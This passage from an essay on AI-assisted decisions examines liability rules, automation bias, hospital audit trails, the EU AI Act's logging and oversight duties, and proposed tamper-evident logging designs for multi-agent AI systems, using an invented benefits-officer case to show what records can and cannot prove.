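When the user judges the program's accuracy correctly, the best rule is for her to pay for all of the harm. Suppose each wrong prediction causes £1,000 of damage, and a better version of the program is wrong 2% of the time instead of 5%. The better version saves a user who pays for the damage an average of £30 per use, so she is willing to pay up to that much more per use for it. This gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the program even though it is not liable, and gives the user a reason to make the right amount of effort.

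This no longer holds if the user overrates the program. Someone who believes both versions are almost always right will not pay £30 more for the better one, and will put too little effort into her own judgement. Making the manufacturer bear part of the cost can then bring its investment closer to the ideal. It can also increase the user's effort, but only if effort and accuracy interact in certain ways. The experiments on automation bias therefore matter for the choice of rule, because the more people overrate these programs, the weaker the case for making users bear the whole cost.

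Obidzinski and Oytana's model also assumes that nobody can observe how hard the user thought, so a court cannot make her liability depend on whether she was careful enough. The cost of the harm has to be allocated by a fixed share instead. But the user in the model buys the program, pays for the harm and does the thinking, whereas in a benefits department different people do these things. Making the department pay gives it a reason to buy a better program, but whether the officer then thinks harder depends on the time, training and access the department gives her.

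There is less evidence about how real reviewers respond to the prospect of blame. In the car experiment, people who held the program responsible were misled more often, which suggests that feeling responsible may help. However, Beck and colleagues' bonus had no effect. None of these experiments exposed a reviewer to a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing.

Liability might even make reviewers defer more to AI, producing the automation bias they are supposed to prevent. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement that proves wrong will count against them. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. A benefits officer would likewise learn to follow the summary if her managers punished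 her whenever departing from it turned out badly, but never for following it.

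## Whether records can show what a reviewer was able to know

The researchers in those experiments knew what every participant had on the screen because they had put it there. Someone investigating a real decision a year later has only the records that survive. Good records can establish most of what the benefits officer could have seen, but not what she understood. Laws that mandate logs seldom require the entries that would most help her or the claimant.

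### From the archive to the officer's mind

An investigator would have to prove five things, each harder than the last, to conclude that the officer knew what was in the consultant's letter.

| What has to be true | Records that support it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The letter was in the file when she decided | The time it arrived and a stored copy | Whether she could reach it |
| She could have opened it | The permissions on her account that day, and a check that the link worked | Whether she had any sign that it was there |
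| Her screen displayed it, or a link to it | A copy of the screen, or a list of what the system sent to it | Whether she looked at that part of the screen |
| She opened it | Her user name, the document's number, and the times of opening and closing | Whether she read it, or whether a colleague was using her account |
| She understood it | Only indirect evidence, such as notes, questions and corrections | What she had in mind |

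An entry showing that she opened the letter would also settle most of the earlier points, since nobody can open a document that is missing or locked. If there is no such entry, she may have ignored a working link or never had one. A log that records only what people open can therefore help show that a reviewer was at fault, but it can rarely show that she wasn't. For that, the department needs a record of what her account could not do, and a restriction on her account may leave no trace if she never tried to open the letter. The account's current settings can't fill this gap, because an administrator may have changed them since.

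Adding detail to a record cannot prove that the officer understood what she read. A camera that tracked her eyes could show that she looked at the line about walking, but not that she understood what it meant for the claim. A note asking the consultant to clarify a measurement would be good evidence that she understood the letter, because such a question is hard to write otherwise, but most decisions produce no evidence of this kind.

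### What hospital audit trails can prove

Hospitals have more experience with these records than almost anyone else. Since 2005, American health privacy rules have required most of them to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. The rules were mainly meant to protect confidentiality, for instance by catching staff who look up a neighbour or a celebrity. Lawyers for injured patients then realised that the same *audit trail* could show whether a doctor had opened a test result before sending the patient home.

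In *Gilbert v Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York judge ordered a hospital to disclose an audit trail that could show what part an emergency doctor had played in a patient's care. A New York appeal court ordered similar disclosure in *Vargas v Lee* (2019), for the period just after an operation, because the trail could bear directly on the care the patient had received. In both cases, the patients' lawyers only had to show that the trail was likely to contain something relevant, and the court was not deciding whether the doctors had been negligent.

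Suppose a laboratory posts a dangerously high potassium result at 14:05, and a doctor discharges the patient at 14:30. If the audit trail shows that she opened the results page at 14:20, she will struggle to argue that the result was unavailable to her. If she first opened it at 18:00, after the patient collapsed, she probably did not know of the result at 14:30, though a nurse could have telephoned her. The trail would also show whether anyone rewrote the notes that evening. But if the page listed forty results, the trail would not show whether she noticed that one. If she had left a shared computer logged in, the trail might not even show that she was the person reading.

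The European Court of Human Rights considered a case involving inadequate access records in *I v Finland* (2008). A nurse with HIV, who was a patient at the hospital where she worked, suspected that colleagues had read her records. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent consultations, identified the department but not the person, and deleted this information once the file was returned to the archive. The Finnish courts rejected her claim for compensation because she could not prove that anyone had looked without good reason.

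The European court held that Finland had failed to protect her private life, although it did not find that any colleague had read her file. It thought that making her prove improper access overlooked the hospital's poor record-keeping, and that a proper log would have put her in a better position. The case concerned the confidentiality of medical data, so it does not directly help someone who complains that an official read too little. But its reasoning fits the disability claimant well, because he too lacks evidence that only the organisation could have kept.

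### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has unusually detailed rules on human oversight and logs for *high-risk* systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The Act does not apply in Britain, but it is a useful test of how much a modern logging law would have shown about the benefits officer.

A summarising program might be exempt from these rules. The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that only carry out a preparatory task for an assessment, and its preamble gives text processing and file searching as examples. A supplier could argue that condensing a medical file is also preparatory. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and determining which facts about a man's health an officer sees goes well beyond preparation. Until a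 regulator or court settles the point, suppliers have a good reason to claim the exemption, though they must document their assessment if they do.

If the program is high-risk, its supplier has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of the oversight rule, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the program's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the program. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires *deployers*, the organisations that use such programs, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

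Most of these abilities concern the program, but the officer may have lacked the letter. "Support" could sensibly be read to include access to the original file and time to read it, though the Act does not specify this. Even the duties it does specify are hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts effective oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address.

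The logging rules are less specific. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, to the supplier's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which entries the log must contain.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. For these systems, the log must also record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, and the input that produced a match. A related rule requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU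 lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and there may then be no verifiers to record.

So a benefits department could comply with Article 12 without its log naming the officer who reviewed a summary or recording what she could open. Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends recording more. Its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025) includes the user's identity among the usual contents of a log, and its example of a system for promoting employees records who reviewed each candidate's profile. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, gives similar advice in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. In its view, an organisation can prove oversight with a named reviewer, her authority to decide and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong, but not with an organisational chart alone.

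Suppliers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers logs that the AI system itself generates. If the officer opens letters in a separate archive program, the record of whether she opened one may fall outside the Act.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits, hiring and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for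 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A department that installed its program in 2026 and did not significantly change the design could therefore operate it for nearly four years before these duties apply.

The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A certificate from a course offered to meet this duty would be weak evidence that the officer could judge a summary.

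### When the records are missing

A duty to keep records helps a claimant much more if breaching it affects the case. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives this advantage to people injured by defective products. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (Mondaq, *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*). Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

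Under the European Parliament's directive *Liability for defective products*, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts must presume a defect in several situations, including when the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, or when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law. Courts must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions.

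This could greatly help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but it could not help the disability claimant, whose loss is financial. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. It also allows claims against those who make or supply a product, whereas the claimant's complaint is mostly about a department that used one.

The AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would have come closer. It covered fault-based claims, including some against organisations that use AI. A court could have ordered disclosure about a high-risk system, presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused, and in some cases presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so that October (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues,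 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).

The withdrawal probably did not leave the benefits claimant worse off. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice to a human who then acted, on the ground that the harm is then no harder to trace than it would be without AI. The officer's case casts doubt on that reasoning, because it is hard to find out whether she could have known better, even though the refusal is easy to trace to her signature.

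*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. Lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), published in October. A new proposal that kept the old exclusion would still fail most people subject to a decision that a human signed.

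Courts also have older rules for evidence that someone has destroyed. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to value them as stones of the finest quality. The American rule for electronic records is more cautious. Since 2015, federal courts have been able to presume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless, the court can do only what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.

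That rule also applies only to data that a party should have preserved because it was involved in a lawsuit or could expect one. English courts also expect parties to preserve documents once they contemplate litigation. A department that deletes its records every day, as the Canadian immigration department did with Chinook's notes, will usually have destroyed them before any such duty begins. Neither a rule about destroyed evidence nor the rule in *Jones v Dunkel* helps much when nobody made a log. A claimant then needs a law that requires the log and sets out what follows in his own case if it is missing.

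### Designing the record in advance

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh set out what such a law might require. They borrow from administrative law the idea that a reviewer examines how a decision was made as well as its result. They call a process *reviewable* if the organisation has kept enough technical and organisational records for a reviewer to do this. The records should cover why the organisation commissioned the system, how developers built it, how staff used it in decisions, and how the organisation investigates the system's performance afterwards.

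For the benefits department, this means keeping records of the purchase, the tests on medical letters and the decision to set forty cases a day, as well as the officer's clicks. These records would show who shaped the information available to her. Cobbe, Lee and Singh also warn against collecting everything. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who need them, since a tribunal can do little with a million lines of logged code events.

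Their approach mostly assumes that the organisation keeps honest records, but two designs from 2026 do not rely on this. Both are for groups of AI agents that pass work to one another, not for a person reading summaries, but they address the same problem of investigating someone who also runs the log. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the assumption that "the record is produced by the suspects" and places recorders outside the agents' control, at the points where an agent must call a model, use a tool, send a message, write to memory or delegate a task.

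A log has *integrity* if nobody has altered its entries. A *hash* can show this, because it is a short code calculated from a record and changes if the record does. But a log with integrity can still lack an entry that matters, so it also needs *completeness*. To show completeness, the recorder numbers its entries in order, so that a jump from 41 to 43 exposes a deletion. This works only for events that pass through a recorder, so a telephone call between two officers would leave no gap in the numbers.

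Sardianos and colleagues then limit what an investigator may claim according to the evidence available.

| Grade | Evidence | What an investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from ordinary traces | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed log with proof of integrity and completeness, from one recorder | What the system recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus reruns that show what would have happened otherwise | What caused the harm |
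| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent recorders in different organisations | Which person or organisation the harm leads back to |

Under HANSARD, the organisation fixes the highest attainable grade before anything goes wrong, in a signed statement of what it will record. Without a sealed log, every finding stays at E0, however thorough the later investigation. The statement also lets a tribunal distinguish between a record the organisation never promised and one that has disappeared. Applying the rules on destroyed evidence requires this distinction, which ordinary records rarely provide. HANSARD produces evidence and measurements but, as Sardianos and colleagues put it, "never a verdict". It is so far only a design, and nobody has shown that it is affordable at full scale.

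In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) go further and produce a graded verdict, which they intend as an input to human and legal judgement. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. Audita then looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. It may have to hold other events fixed to find one, and the more messages and fixed events it needs, the lower the grade of responsibility. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, each sender gets a grade of one half. The verdict separately states whether the sender broke a duty, so a sender can be a cause without being at fault.

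If a message is missing, Audita calculates each grade with and without it and reports the range. Deleting records can only widen that range, so a guilty party cannot fully clear itself by deleting them. Deletion also cannot raise the minimum grade for a party whose own messages are all intact. In tests with groups of language models, Audita made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as the standard approach, in which another model reads the log and names a culprit.

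Without a log, the officer's responsibility could be anything from none to a large share, so a range is an honest way to describe the gap in the evidence. A tribunal would still need a burden of proof to reach a decision.

Neither design transfers fully to human reviewers, because both rely on running events again. An investigator can give the same program the same file with the consultant's letter in a readable format and see whether the summary changes, but can't rerun the officer's original review with the letter on her screen. The nearest substitute is to give the file to other officers, which shows what a typical officer would have done but not what she would have done. Even with the best log, evidence about her part of the decision could therefore reach HANSARD's grade E2 only by analogy.

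### The log the department should have kept

A simple log could be useful in the officer's case. In this invented example, she had a working link and did not use it.

| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 11:40 | Archive stored document 7: hospital letter, two pages |
| 2 | 9 March, 02:15 | Program version 4.2 summarised documents 1 to 6 and skipped document 7 as an unreadable scan |
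| 3 | 9 March, 10:02:10 | Officer 318 opened the case, one of 40 assigned to her that day |
| 4 | 9 March, 10:02:11 | Screen displayed the summary and links to documents 1 to 7, with no warning about document 7 |
| 5 | 9 March, 10:02:11 | Permissions check: officer 318 could open documents 1 to 7 |
| 6 | 9 March, 10:06:05 | Officer 318 signed the refusal; documents opened: none |

Most of this is ordinary information for a log. AESIA's list of typical contents includes the user, the time, the program's version, its input and any alerts. The log shows that the letter had been in the file for a week and that the officer could have opened it but did not do so in this system. It also shows that the program skipped the letter without alerting her, which is the department's failure. It does not show whether she noticed the seventh link, could have read seven documents in four minutes, or would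 have understood the consultant's shorthand. Her training record and a trial with other officers might help answer those questions.

Each missing entry creates a different doubt, and some are much easier to resolve than others.

| Missing entry | What becomes uncertain | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the letter reached the file before the refusal | Post room and scanning records |
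| 2 | Whether the program could not read the letter or read it and left it out | A rerun of the same version on the same file |
| 3 | When she started and how busy she was | Rotas and the team's daily figures |
| 4 | Whether anything told her the letter existed | A training manual that pictures the screen |
| 5 | Whether the link would have worked for her | Backups of account settings, or colleagues in the same role |
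| 6, list of opened documents | Whether she ignored the letter after reading it or never opened it | Perhaps nowhere, unless the archive keeps its own log |

The officer has most to lose if entry 5 is missing, because that entry would clear her if her account was locked. The final entry, "Documents opened: none", is evidence only if the system would have recorded an opening. A blank space could mean that she opened nothing or that nobody had switched the recording on. The numbers in the left-hand column also help, because a jump from 4 to 6 shows that an entry is missing, whereas an unnumbered log would look complete.

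Suppose the department keeps this log for exactly six months and deletes it on 9 September. The claimant's lawyer finds the letter the following March. The letter, the summary and the signed refusal survive, so a tribunal can still see that the refusal was wrong. But everything the log could have shown about the officer is gone, which leaves her in the same position as if the department had never kept one. A court would probably not penalise the department for deleting the log unless it had reason to expect a dispute before then.

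Sardianos and colleagues call six months short compared with the time litigation takes. For benefits it is plainly too short, because in Britain a claimant with a good reason for the delay can ask the department to reconsider a disability benefit decision up to 13 months after it, and there is no time limit for correcting an official error. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which arguably already rules out six months for a system used in benefit decisions. A department could keep the log for as long as anyone can challenge the decision and suspend deletion as soon as someone does. AESIA similarly advises that nobody should destroy records involved in legal proceedings until their deletion is authorised.

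### What logging costs

A log detailed enough to clear the officer also records every pause in her day. A manager could use it to rank officers by speed, which would add to the pressure that makes them skip letters. Staff also have a privacy interest in these records. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why bank employees had consulted his data. He could not learn their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the employees' rights had to be considered. A department could follow the same approach by opening an individual officer's log only when someone disputes a decision, and using totals for everything else.

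Logging can also encourage empty gestures. If managers treat an opened document as proof of care, officers will learn to open all seven for a second each, just as a decision-maker can let time pass without thinking. A box labelled "I have read the evidence" is worse, because ticking it takes even less effort. This is a good reason to prioritize entries about what the department did, such as the officer's permissions, her caseload and the list of documents that the program skipped. She cannot fake these entries, and they are also the most useful for deciding whether she could have known.

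Recording what an officer types to a language model might make her less candid, though recording permissions and links does not. If she asks "is there anything here that supports this man's claim?", her question is better evidence that she really considered the claim than any timestamp. But she may stop asking such questions, or ask them only for show, if she expects a lawyer to read them aloud. One compromise is to record that she asked something and which documents the answer used, and to protect her exact words more strictly, releasing them only if a court decides that the case depends on them. This would sometimes hide the best evidence of what she understood, but claimants benefit more from officers asking these questions than from having a record of them.

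The organisation under investigation usually still controls the log. It can easily reduce suspicion of tampering by sending a hash of each day's entries to an outside body, such as its auditor, which could then detect later changes without seeing any claimant's data. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping such hashes for years, even after the content is gone. But a hash can only confirm that a surviving record is unchanged. It cannot recover a deleted record or show that the original entry was true. If the Post Office had lodged a hash of each branch's accounts every night, sub-postmasters could have exposed later tampering with those records, but not a bug that had entered a false shortfall from the start. To detect such a bug, someone outside the organisation has to be able to test the system that writes the log.
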